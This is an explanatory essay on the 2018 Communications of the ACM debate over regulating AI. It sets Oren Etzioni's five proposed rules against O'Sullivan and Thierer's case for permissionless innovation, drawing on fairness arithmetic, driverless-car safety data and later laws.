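# The 2018 Communications of the ACM debate on regulating AI between Oren Etzioni and Andrea O'Sullivan

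## What was the debate, and who took part?

In December 2018 the computing magazine Communications of the ACM printed two short essays on whether governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote the first. He wanted governments to regulate uses of AI but not research on it. Andrea O'Sullivan and Adam Thierer replied that governments should allow AI by default and deal with harms as they appear. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that promotes market-oriented policy.

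The United States had no general law on AI at the time and no agency in charge of it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used its existing powers over AI in medicine, as did the Securities and Exchange Commission over automated trading and the federal highway safety agency over driverless cars. The AI being debated was also narrower than today's. Examples in the debate include self-driving cars, software that scores prisoners for future risk, smart speakers, and a program at the review site Yelp that sorts restaurant photos. Chatbots that could draft a contract or write a working program reached the public about four years later.

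### Two essays and a video

*Communications of the ACM* is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing researchers and professionals. It published the two essays as opinion pieces in volume 61, issue 12, under the heading "Point/Counterpoint". Etzioni's Point, *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?* (2018), begins on page 30 and is subtitled "Yes, and Here's How". The Counterpoint, *Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, by O'Sullivan and Thierer (2018), is on pages 33 to 35.

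The magazine credits the Counterpoint to both O'Sullivan and Thierer, though people who describe the exchange as Etzioni against O'Sullivan leave him out. Thierer speaks against Etzioni in the six-minute video the magazine made to accompany the essays, and the magazine's caption lists him as "co-author". O'Sullivan's name comes first in the byline, which may be why he gets left out. The omission matters a little because the Counterpoint applies to AI an argument that Thierer had made for years about technology in general, most fully in his book *Permissionless Innovation*.

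Etzioni thinks regulation is necessary to prevent harm, but also that it is clumsy, slow, easy for politicians to distort, and poorly suited to a fast-moving field. He therefore proposes regulating AI applications in areas such as transport and medicine, but not AI research. He offers five guidelines (on weapons, legal responsibility, disclosure, privacy and bias) and wants existing agencies to apply them.

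O'Sullivan and Thierer see two broad options for a government that faces a new technology. It can set limits or bans beforehand, or it can let people go ahead and step in after something has gone wrong. For most AI they recommend letting people go ahead, because they expect early restrictions to keep life-saving products from those who need them. But they think "killer robots" and the profiling software that governments use in law enforcement may need controls. Much of the disagreement is about when a government should act and who has to prove what before it does, although the titles suggest a simple yes and no.

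### How the authors came to the question

By 2018, American lawyers had been proposing new regulators for robots and algorithms for several years. Ryan Calo, a law professor, suggested a Federal Robotics Commission in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution. Matthew Scherer, an attorney, proposed an "Artificial Intelligence Development Act" and an agency to go with it in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). Andrew Tutt wanted an "FDA for algorithms" called the National Algorithmic Technology Safety Administration. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy held public workshops on AI in 2016 and asked for written comments that June.

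Thierer and O'Sullivan (then writing as Andrea Castillo) submitted their filing, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on 22 July. It criticized the agency proposals. They said the more ambitious plans would make developers submit their products to a regulator for certification, and even the mildest would set up a body to advise other officials on AI policy. They objected that regulators would be guessing at harms that might never occur, and that nobody could sensibly regulate "artificial intelligence" before defining it. Their model was American internet policy of the 1990s, which they credited with the rise of the digital economy. They conceded that some AI might create substantial risks to the public and deserve closer attention, but they gave no test for identifying it.

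A year later, Thierer and O'Sullivan expanded the filing into a 54-page paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017), reusing some passages almost word for word. Their co-author was Raymond Russell, an undergraduate who had been a Google Policy Fellow at Mercatus. The paper added economic forecasts, long discussions of jobs and algorithmic bias, and a comparison of American and European internet policy. The Counterpoint has room for only a fraction of this material, so readers need the paper for the reasoning behind its claims.

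According to the paper's biographical notes, Thierer was a senior research fellow at Mercatus. He had been president of the Progress & Freedom Foundation and had worked at the Cato Institute and the Heritage Foundation, all think tanks that favour free markets. O'Sullivan managed Mercatus's technology policy programme while studying for a doctorate in economics, and had written on Bitcoin, cybersecurity and government surveillance. Both approached AI as another technology that governments might hold back.

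Etzioni was an AI researcher who ran the Allen Institute and was a professor of computer science at the University of Washington. In 1994, he and a colleague, Daniel Weld, had written about how hard it is to give a machine a usable definition of "harm". His first long statement on regulation was *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, which he wrote with his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, and published in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology in the summer of 2017.

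The two Etzionis agreed with a Stanford University study panel that it would be a mistake to regulate "AI" in general, since the term has no clear definition and the risks differ between fields. They thought the fear of machines outgrowing human control was too speculative to justify limits on research, because even a very intelligent machine has no goals of its own. They did support limits on particular applications. They favoured a pause in developing autonomous weapons and wanted governments to explore a ban on weapons that operate without human input.

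They also suggested oversight software, which they called "AI Guardians", to keep other AI systems within set limits. A guardian could, for instance, stop a driverless car from copying human drivers who speed. If a review of the evidence showed the need, the president would also appoint a national commission on job losses, modelled on the 9/11 Commission. Etzioni dropped both ideas from the Point but kept the concern about weapons and the distinction between AI as a field and AI in use.

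On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island, that AI endangered the existence of human civilization in a way that car accidents or faulty drugs did not. According to Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face as a Civilization'*, Musk called AI a rare case for acting early, since "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late". WBUR (2017), a Boston radio station, summarized this as a call to regulate before it's "too late", and Etzioni later quoted it as "before it's too late".

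Musk also argued that only a regulator could make all the companies pause together to check their AI for safety, because a company that paused alone would hear from shareholders that a competitor was moving faster. He added that he opposed overregulation in general.

Etzioni answered in a New York Times opinion piece that September, which The Community Voice, a Kansas newspaper, reprinted. He called Musk's view "alarmist" and accused him of confusing the science with science fiction. Etzioni also argued from competition, but between countries, saying that if the United States slowed its AI research, China would overtake it. Both men described a competition that no participant could leave on its own. Musk concluded that someone must slow all the participants, while Etzioni concluded that the United States must continue its research and guide its direction.

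To steer AI, Etzioni began with the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov published in 1942. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm; it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Etzioni found the laws elegant but too vague to use because they don't define "harm". He proposed three rules instead. An AI system must obey the laws that apply to its human operator, it must disclose that it is not human, and it must not keep or pass on confidential information without the source's approval.

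These are three of the five guidelines in the Point, as Etzioni says in a footnote. The first of the five is a ban on AI weapons, which he had mentioned in the newspaper without numbering it, and a rule on bias is new. The Point omits his newspaper demand for an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system. It still uses Musk as the chief example of the "alarmists" whose influence might lead to hasty rules.

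### The terms of the argument

Both sides use a few ideas from the wider debate about technology and law. The *precautionary principle* holds that a government may restrict a new technology before anyone has proved that it does harm. A weak version permits early action without requiring it. For example, food inspectors apply this version when they pull a batch of lettuce from the shops while the laboratory is still testing it. The Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies* summarises work by Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, who define the principle in roughly this way and are sympathetic to it.

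A strong version moves the burden of proof to the developer. For example, the maker of a new medicine has to satisfy the FDA that it is safe before selling it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes the principle for AI, used the strong version in a press release, describing the principle as a demand that those who propose a technology prove it will not cause harm (ITIF, 2019). In these two cases, at least, supporters of the principle define it more mildly than its opponents do.

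O'Sullivan and Thierer have defined the precautionary principle in more than one way. In their 2016 filing and the 2017 paper, it means that developers may not proceed until they can prove their product will cause no harm of any kind. In the Counterpoint, it covers any limit or ban that policymakers set beforehand because they judge the risk too great, and does not specify who must prove what. Etzioni's guidelines are hardly precautionary by the earlier definition, since he asks no developer to prove a product harmless before release, but his ban on AI weapons plainly fits the later one.

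*Permissionless innovation* is the opposite default. Thierer and colleagues define it as allowing experiments with new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. For example, anyone can start a podcast without asking permission, but opening a bar requires a liquor licence. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer later compared the two defaults to a green and a red light, and acknowledged that many hybrids lie between them.

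Thierer still sees a role for law, despite what the name suggests. As Winter and Bullock summarise his position in *Radical Optionality*, government would keep enforcing existing laws and help industry regulate itself. He also allows for precaution in extreme cases. In an interview with the R Street Institute, *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he reserved it for harm that is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". Read literally, this requires a danger to meet all five conditions, which is a very high bar.

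Lawyers also distinguish *rules in advance* (ex ante) from *remedies afterwards* (ex post). Requiring people to pass a driving test before they drive alone is a rule in advance, while a lawsuit against a driver who has hit a cyclist is a remedy afterwards. The 2017 paper lists remedies of this second kind that already cover AI, including class actions and claims for defective products or breach of contract.

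A rule can apply in advance without being precautionary. Seat-belt requirements, for example, bind every carmaker before any particular crash, but legislators adopted them after decades of road deaths rather than on suspicion alone. Etzioni's disclosure rule would likewise bind the makers of bots from the start, and he defends it by pointing to political bots that had already spread propaganda.

*Soft law* means codes of conduct, standards and best practices that guide behaviour without being legally binding. For example, an American cinema that turns a child away from a violent film is following the film industry's rating system, not a statute. Thierer and colleagues cited the safety requirements for personal care robots that the International Organization for Standardization issued in 2014. They expected soft law to provide much of the oversight of AI, though they admitted that the strongest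 members of an informal body can take control of it, and that outsiders may find this harder to see and undo than in an ordinary agency.

Etzioni also saw a use for soft law. In the Point, he recommended the Partnership on AI, a group in which Microsoft, Apple and other companies work out best practices, as one place to start discussing applications that no agency yet covers. He expected these talks to help find an agency to regulate them. Thierer and his co-authors had named the same group a year earlier, but as an example of what should usually come before regulation.

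## What five rules did Etzioni propose, and can they be applied?

None of Etzioni's five rules is worded like a statute, and most get a single paragraph in the Point. He says the one on privacy would need new legislation. Legislators have since written laws on liability, disclosure and bias as well, and diplomats are still negotiating over weapons.

### No AI weapons

Etzioni's first rule is "Don't weaponize AI". He starts with weapons because he considers them the worst case. Here he agrees with Musk and quotes a letter to the United Nations in which Musk and other technology leaders warned that autonomous weapons would make wars larger and too fast for people to follow. The letter also warned that terrorists and despots could turn such weapons on civilians, and that hackers could make them misbehave. Etzioni wants regulations against cyberweapons too.

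None of the existing agencies he names, such as the Federal Trade Commission, sets rules for the armed forces, so a ban would require a treaty, or at least a decision by each government about its own military. It would also require a definition of an AI weapon, which he doesn't offer. In their 2017 article, he and his father used Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, as an example of a weapon that keeps a human involved. A bioethics scholar at the Hastings Center objected, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Eyes on AI*, that nobody was proposing to ban defensive systems like that one. The scholar thought the central question was how much "meaningful human control" a weapon needs, even when a person is supervising it. For example, an operator who has two seconds to approve each target is involved but may have little control. Etzioni doesn't address this question in the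 Point before moving on with the words "Now that the worst case is handled", and his rule, read literally, would forbid Iron Dome.

Governments have not settled how to regulate killer robots. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking for two more years and work out a possible accord by 2028. The countries made no commitment to binding rules, and any one of the 128 parties to the convention can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

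### Responsibility for what an AI does

Under the second rule, an AI is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator. Etzioni wants an AI's owners, operators and builders to be responsible for what it does, so that they cannot use "the AI did it" as an excuse. In the 2017 article that The Community Voice reprinted, his examples included AI systems that manipulate stock prices, drive through red lights, or entrap people on behalf of the FBI.

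The Point applies the rule to a driverless car that has an accident. The owner is initially responsible, but if a technical defect contributed, the manufacturer shares responsibility in proportion to its fault. Suppose the car hits a cyclist, who loses $100,000 in medical bills and wages. If a court attributes 70% of the fault to a badly designed sensor and 30% to the owner, who ignored a warning to clean it, the manufacturer owes $70,000 and the owner owes $30,000. Etzioni thinks existing law can divide responsibility this way, and he is probably right for cases like this one.

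Liability is harder to assign when nobody has done anything wrong. Suppose the owner looked after the car and was reading in the back seat, and the engineers find no defect, only an unusual street scene that the software misread. A negligence claim against the owner fails because the owner took reasonable care. A claim against the manufacturer usually needs a defect, and the cyclist may not be able to prove one in software that learned its behaviour from data. Etzioni writes that the owner is "considered immediately responsible", which suggests that the owner would be liable even without fault. He doesn't say whether he wants such a rule or thinks the law already provides it.

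Existing law was enough to settle a small Canadian case about a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could claim the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued his ticket. The airline's policy page excluded claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

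Since January 2026, California has barred people who developed, modified or used an AI from defending themselves by saying that it caused the harm autonomously. The state passed this law even though no defendant was known to have succeeded with that defence, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which cites the Air Canada case as an attempt. Business groups had feared that the bill would keep relevant evidence out of court, but the enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

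The California law is narrower than the change to the common law that Etzioni asked for in 2017. He wanted to stop people from pleading that they failed to understand or anticipate what their AI did, a defense California still allows. The maker of the driverless car could not argue that the car acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the accident, and the cyclist might still get nothing.

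### Disclosure

The third rule is that an AI must clearly disclose that it is not human. Etzioni was thinking of political bots, poker bots and Twitter chatbots. In 2017 he had also cited Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant that fooled students on an online course at Georgia Tech.

A bot that talks to people can easily say that it is a bot, but the rule is less clear when a person signs a letter that an AI wrote. The rule also does little about one of Etzioni's own examples, a fake video of Barack Obama by researchers at the University of Washington. Such a video misleads viewers about what Obama said, but they are not talking to a bot. Propagandists also have good reason to ignore the rule, and a regulator has to find them before it can enforce it.

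California already had a law on bots when the Point appeared, although Etzioni doesn't mention it. The governor signed it on 28 September 2018, and it took effect the following July. *Siri* (2018), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The law covers much less than Etzioni's rule. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* shows that it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity only where the aim is to deceive them into a purchase or sale, or to influence their vote. Jill Watson did neither, so the law would not have stopped it from passing as human to students.

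A bill to widen the law passed the state Assembly by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025 but stalled in a Senate committee that August, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records. California did pass a law on companion chatbots that year. According to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, an operator that knows a user is a minor must tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them every three hours.

The European Union has come closer to Etzioni's rule. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required providers of chatbots and voice assistants to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026). But the law firm Sidley notes an exemption for systems legally authorized to detect or investigate crime. Police might therefore be able to use an undercover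 bot without disclosing that it is an AI, which is close to the FBI entrapment that worried Etzioni in 2017.

### Confidential information

Etzioni's fourth rule forbids an AI to retain or disclose confidential information without the source's explicit prior approval. He proposes it because household devices pick up so much information. Smart speakers hear conversations, a talking doll may hear a child's secrets, and a robot vacuum cleaner maps the home and its manufacturer could sell the map. He calls the rule "a fairly radical departure" from American data policy and accepts that it would require legislation.

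Etzioni doesn't define "confidential" or say who counts as the source. If a dinner guest describes an illness within range of a smart speaker, the speaker's owner may have agreed to the recording, but the guest has not. The rule also doesn't clearly cover information that an AI infers. A shop's software might infer from a customer's purchases that she is pregnant, even if she has told no one. People could also give "explicit prior approval" by ticking a box without reading what they are agreeing to.

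Congress considered general privacy bills in 2022 and 2024 and passed neither. Americans rely instead on federal laws for particular kinds of data, such as health records, and on state laws. Etzioni's rule would require companies to ask first, but state laws often let them collect information until someone objects. California, for example, has tightened its law on data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. According to Tech Policy Press, the change requires brokers to disclose whether they shared data with generative AI companies in the past year and gives them 45 days to process a request to opt out.

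### Bias and the loan example

The last rule is that AI "must not increase any bias that already exists in our systems". Etzioni illustrates it with a hypothetical lender whose data show that 60% of white borrowers default, compared with 20% of people of colour. White borrowers would therefore be the ones disadvantaged, the reverse of the usual concern. An algorithm that learns from such data will treat race as a predictor of default. This protects the lender, but Etzioni objects that it also builds the pattern into future lending, which he calls "morally reprehensible". He says there are mathematical methods to ensure that algorithms add no extra bias, and that regulations must ensure their use.

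Bias has several reasonable definitions, and they conflict. Suppose the lender's model labels some applicants "will default". In both groups, the label is right 80% of the time and the model identifies 80% of the people who would default, which seems even-handed. The results for 1,000 borrowers in each group are as follows.

| | White borrowers | Borrowers of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 600 | 200 |
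| Would repay | 400 | 800 |
| Defaulters correctly labelled | 480 | 160 |
| Reliable borrowers wrongly labelled | 120 | 40 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly labelled | 30% | 5% |

Among white borrowers, the model correctly flags 80% of the 600 defaulters, which is 480 people. Since 80% of the people it flags are defaulters, it must flag 600 in total, including 120 who would have repaid. Those 120 are 30% of the 400 reliable white borrowers. The same calculation gives 5% for borrowers of colour, so a reliable white borrower is six times as likely as a reliable borrower of colour to be wrongly flagged.

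Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published the general formula in 2017 while studying software that predicts reoffending. Let *p* be the share of a group that defaults, *v* the share of "will default" labels that are right, and *c* the share of defaulters that the model catches. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly labels *cpN*. For every correct label there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong labels by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who would repay gives the share of reliable borrowers who get the wrong label:

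wrong-label rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*

For white borrowers this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, and for borrowers of colour it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on how many people default, which the lender does not choose. If two groups default at different rates, *v*, *c* and the wrong-label rate cannot all be equal across them unless the model never gives a wrong label or never catches a defaulter.

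The lender can equalize the wrong-label rate, but then the groups will differ on another measure. Suppose it gets the rate down to 5% in both groups and still catches 80% of defaulters. The label is then right 96% of the time for white borrowers but only 80% of the time for borrowers of colour. If the lender keeps the wrong-label rate at 5% and also holds the label at 80% right for both groups, it catches only 80 of the 600 white defaulters. If it instead refused the same share of each group, say 40%, it would refuse 400 borrowers of colour when only 200 would default, so at least half of those refusals would be mistakes.

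Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result in 2016 for systems that give people a risk score instead of a label. So there are methods for meeting a chosen definition of fairness, but someone has to choose the definition first, and mathematics can't settle whether refusing a borrower who would have repaid is worse than lending to one who defaults. Etzioni partly recognizes this when, a few lines later, he calls bias a sociological issue that needs ethicists, but he doesn't say which definition a regulator should use.

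His wording does make the rule easier to meet, since an AI only has to avoid making bias worse. If human loan officers had wrongly refused 35% of reliable white borrowers and 5% of other reliable borrowers, the model in the table would narrow the gap from 30 points to 25 and could pass. A regulator would need good records of the old decisions to check this, but lenders rarely learn whether applicants they refused would have repaid.

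Colorado came closest to putting the fifth rule into law. Its AI Act of May 2024 would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It gives people notices, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a right to correct their data, and human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The remaining requirements resemble a demand that Etzioni attached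 to his fifth rule, that people should be able to understand the decisions machines make.

### The Mercatus reply on bias and audits

In 2017 Thierer and colleagues took some of the evidence of algorithmic bias seriously, including Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for typically African-American names brought up advertisements suggesting a criminal record. But they expected companies to fix most such faults themselves, because companies profit from accuracy and lose business to competitors when they predict badly, and because few engineers want a reputation for spreading racism.

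This works for a search engine that returns useless results, but less well for the lender in the table. The lender's model is equally accurate for both groups by two sensible measures, yet it wrongly labels 30% of one group and 5% of the other. Competition on accuracy gives the lender no particular reason to close that gap.

They also argued that an algorithm should be compared with the people it replaces. They quoted the law professor Anupam Chander, who wrote that "the ultimate black box is the human mind" and thought a consciously racist algorithm less likely than a consciously or unconsciously racist official. This is a good point, and Chouldechova's formula supports it in one respect. The formula applies to anyone who sorts people into two piles, so a human loan officer with the same success rates would produce the same 30% and 5%. Etzioni's rule makes a similar comparison by taking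 existing bias as the baseline. But a lender may use the same model at every branch, so a biased model can affect more applicants than one biased loan officer can.

For the bias that remains, Thierer and his co-authors pointed to existing law, writing that it "may be the case" that laws against human discrimination already cover many of the concerns. Federal law has barred lenders from using race in credit decisions since the 1970s, so the lender in Etzioni's example could not openly do what he describes. The harder cases involve a model that isn't given race but relies on something correlated with it, such as a postcode. American law has dealt with these partly through claims of disparate impact, which concern unequal results and don't require proof of intent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such claims low priority, which weakens the case for relying on existing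 law.

Thierer and colleagues objected most sharply to audits. Law professor Danielle Citron wanted the Federal Trade Commission to be able to examine companies' private software, and Frank Pasquale, also a law professor, had proposed a Federal Search Commission to look inside search engines. Thierer and colleagues replied that reading the code of a program that teaches itself may reveal little about what it will do. They added that critics of secret algorithms were proposing to have distant officials inspect the code in private, which would create "a new opaque authority" and be no more transparent than before. Companies might also steer that authority to serve their own interests. They preferred more voluntary disclosure by companies and technical tools that can demonstrate compliance without revealing the code, though they warned that disclosing too much detail would help people game the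 system.

The point about capture is fair and applies to any auditor, but the point about code is weaker, because an auditor can test for bias without reading the code. To fill in the table above, an auditor would need to know only who got the label, who repaid and which group each person belonged to. The lack of outcomes for rejected applicants would be a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the software.

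Thierer and his co-authors made an exception for programs used by the state, such as software that uses past crime data to direct police patrols, or that calculates risk scores for judges in some places to see before sentencing. They wrote that more public oversight of these programs is "perhaps appropriate" because they directly affect the administration of justice. They compared this oversight to the transparency that the public expects of any government contractor, and said that the programs' link to the state, not their nature, justified it. Etzioni was worried about the same programs, but his rule also covers private lenders. The Mercatus exception doesn't cover someone whom a bank wrongly refuses a mortgage, who would have to rely on competition between banks or on a discrimination claim.

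## Why did O'Sullivan and Thierer want AI permitted by default?

O'Sullivan and Thierer accepted in the Counterpoint that AI carries some risks "that should be taken seriously". They objected to letting "speculative fears of an uncertain future" hold back useful products, and warned that a precautionary approach could "leave us all much worse off". The fuller reasoning is in the 2017 paper and in a 2016 filing on driverless cars that Thierer wrote with Caleb Watney, a fellow at Mercatus.

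### From lost benefits to the burden of proof

If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers do, a safety rule that keeps them off the road for a year leaves people to die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. A rule written with an older technology in mind can do this by accident. In *Comment on the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, Thierer and Watney (2016) quoted a former transport official who pointed to 286 references to human drivers in the federal vehicle safety standards. He estimated that a fully self-driving car would violate more than a third of those standards, however well it drove.

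The people harmed by such a rule rarely know it. If a driver dies in an ordinary crash because a safer car arrived late, the death looks like any other road death. Thierer and Watney called it a false positive when a regulator blocks a safe product, and a false negative when a regulator allows a dangerous one. They considered false positives more harmful, because people can see what a dangerous product does and correct it, but never find out what a blocked product would have done.

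Two of their own examples suggest that this goes too far. A wrongful ban can be discovered and lifted, though perhaps only after years of delay. They describe the early ban on commercial use of the internet as a mistake that the government corrected in the early 1990s, after which online commerce took off. They also warn that inventors will move to countries with looser rules. If so, Americans could see the blocked product in use abroad.

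Thierer and colleagues also doubted that regulators can tell which fears will come true. They noted that 11 of the 25 best-paid jobs on a 2015 list were in information technology, and that none of the 11 appeared in government reports from the 1970s and 1980s. A better example is their own prediction that most AI would stay "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, so that share-trading software could not also suggest three Chinese restaurants. Chatbots that could discuss both subjects reached the public five years later. This error supports their view that forecasting is hard, but it also weakens the case for dismissing other people's fears as speculative.

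Forecasts of benefits deserve the same suspicion. The paper cites a study that consultants wrote for Facebook, which estimated that AI would add between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion to the economy over ten years. It also cites a forecast that one market for AI in health care would grow from $634 million in 2014 to $6.6 trillion in 2021. The second figure is almost certainly a mistake for $6.6 billion, since $6.6 trillion would have been more than a quarter of American GDP.

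Thierer and colleagues relied on Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who wrote *Searching for Safety* in 1988, to explain how society could find dangers if nobody can foresee them. Wildavsky argued that regulators "frequently guess wrong about which things are dangerous" and make up for it with blanket prohibitions. Because a general rule covers cases its writers never imagined, it will forbid some actions that would have made people safer. He preferred to let people try things, notice what went wrong and fix it.

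Thierer and colleagues therefore concluded that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty", with opponents of a technology having to prove the harm they allege. This has a clear advantage over strong precaution because developers would not have to prove that a product will never hurt anyone, which is impossible. But developers usually hold the test results and the record of failures, so the rule would place the whole burden of proof on the side with less evidence.

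### What delay would cost on the roads

The best-known numbers in the 2017 paper come from Thierer and Watney's filing. The federal highway safety agency had suggested that it might require its approval before driverless cars could be sold, instead of letting manufacturers certify their own vehicles as they do now. Thierer and Watney estimated how many people would die if this requirement slowed the cars' adoption.

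| Slowdown | Length of rollout | Extra deaths | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | – | – |
| 5% | 31 years | 15,500 | 500 |
| 10% | 33 years | 34,600 | 1,050 |
| 25% | 40 years | 112,400 | 2,800 |
| 50% | 60 years | 378,500 | 6,300 |

For comparison, more than 35,000 people died on American roads in 2015. A "10% slowdown" means that self-driving cars spread at 90% of the original speed, so a 30-year rollout takes about 33 years. During the extra years, people drive many miles that software would have driven more safely.

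The appendix lists the assumptions. Driverless cars start to spread in 2017 along an S-shaped curve and eventually replace 95% of human driving. Human drivers continue to kill 1.106 people per 100 million miles, and total driving grows by 2% a year. Driverless cars begin twice as safe as human drivers and become ten times as safe within 30 years. Each one covers 1.5 times as many miles as the car it replaces, because travel gets cheaper.

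That last assumption weakens their case, and they included it to avoid exaggerating. A car that is twice as safe per mile but drives 1.5 times as far causes 75% as many deaths as the old car, rather than 50%. Under the same assumption, driverless cars less than 1.5 times as safe as human drivers would increase deaths, so a slower rollout would save lives.

So a lot depends on the cars being twice as safe from the first day. Thierer and Watney took this assumption from earlier academic work and supported it with data from Tesla's Autopilot, which had driven 222 million miles with one American death. They admitted that the sample was too small to be reliable. Average drivers would have about 2.5 deaths over that distance, and even at that rate there is roughly a 30% chance of seeing one or none. Autopilot also had a person at the wheel.

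The bigger problem is that approval in this model delays every car but never stops a bad one or leads a manufacturer to fix a fault before launch. The agency had suggested that approval might speed up adoption by making the public more confident, but Thierer and Watney modelled only slowdowns. They said the size of the slowdown was impossible to predict, so 5%, 10% and 25% are illustrations. The table is a fair estimate of the harm from delaying safe cars, but the agency wanted approval because it did not yet know which cars were safe.

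O'Sullivan and Thierer cited aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration approves before sale, as an example of the drawbacks of requiring permission. Approval usually takes three to five years, and the Boeing 787's took eight. The cost of producing civilian aircraft had risen by 167% since 1985, against 43% for cars. They thought the approval process was probably part of the reason, but they didn't estimate how many crashes it had prevented.

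### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has now driven enough miles to test the safety assumption. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The difference is 841 crashes (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Together, the figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, against about 1,025 for human drivers.

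Waymo produced those numbers itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an outside group, also found that its cars crash less often than human drivers. The institute examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). On either measure, Waymo's cars are well over twice as safe as human drivers, so for this company Thierer and Watney's starting assumption now looks cautious. Deaths are harder to judge because, at the human rate in Thierer and Watney's filing, 270 million miles would produce only about three.

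Their timetable has proved less accurate. They cited promises by Ford and Lyft to have large driverless fleets by 2021, which neither company kept. Ford closed its driverless-car venture in 2022 because it thought profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Waymo's entire driving record amounts to less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year. Regulation may have delayed driverless cars, but Ford's reasons for closing its venture were mainly engineering and cost.

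The safety record also can't show that permission by default works, because Waymo built part of it under California's permits. Comparing cities doesn't isolate the effect of regulation either. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. Arizona regulates driverless cars much more lightly than California, yet Phoenix and Los Angeles had nearly the same reductions. Los Angeles and San Francisco differed far more under the same state permits, so local streets and traffic probably matter more than regulation.

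On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier, and another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions, and it also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

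A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous fault. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, so most of the miles used to calculate the 82% figure probably come from other roads. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo also keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes data from older miles a less certain guide to how its current cars perform.

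### How likely must the harm be?

A simple rule shows what is at stake in the burden of proof. Suppose a technology is either safe or harmful, and *p* is the probability that it is harmful. If a government restricts it, society loses a benefit *B* when the technology is safe and avoids a harm *H* when it isn't. Restriction is the better bet when the harm it can expect to avoid exceeds the benefit it can expect to lose:

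*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, which is the same as *p* > *B*/(*B* + *H*)

If the harm and benefit would be equally large, the government should restrict only when the probability of harm exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to about 1% if the harm would be 100 times the benefit, and rises to 80% if the harm would be a quarter of the benefit. Permission by default is therefore plainly right for a program that sorts restaurant photos.

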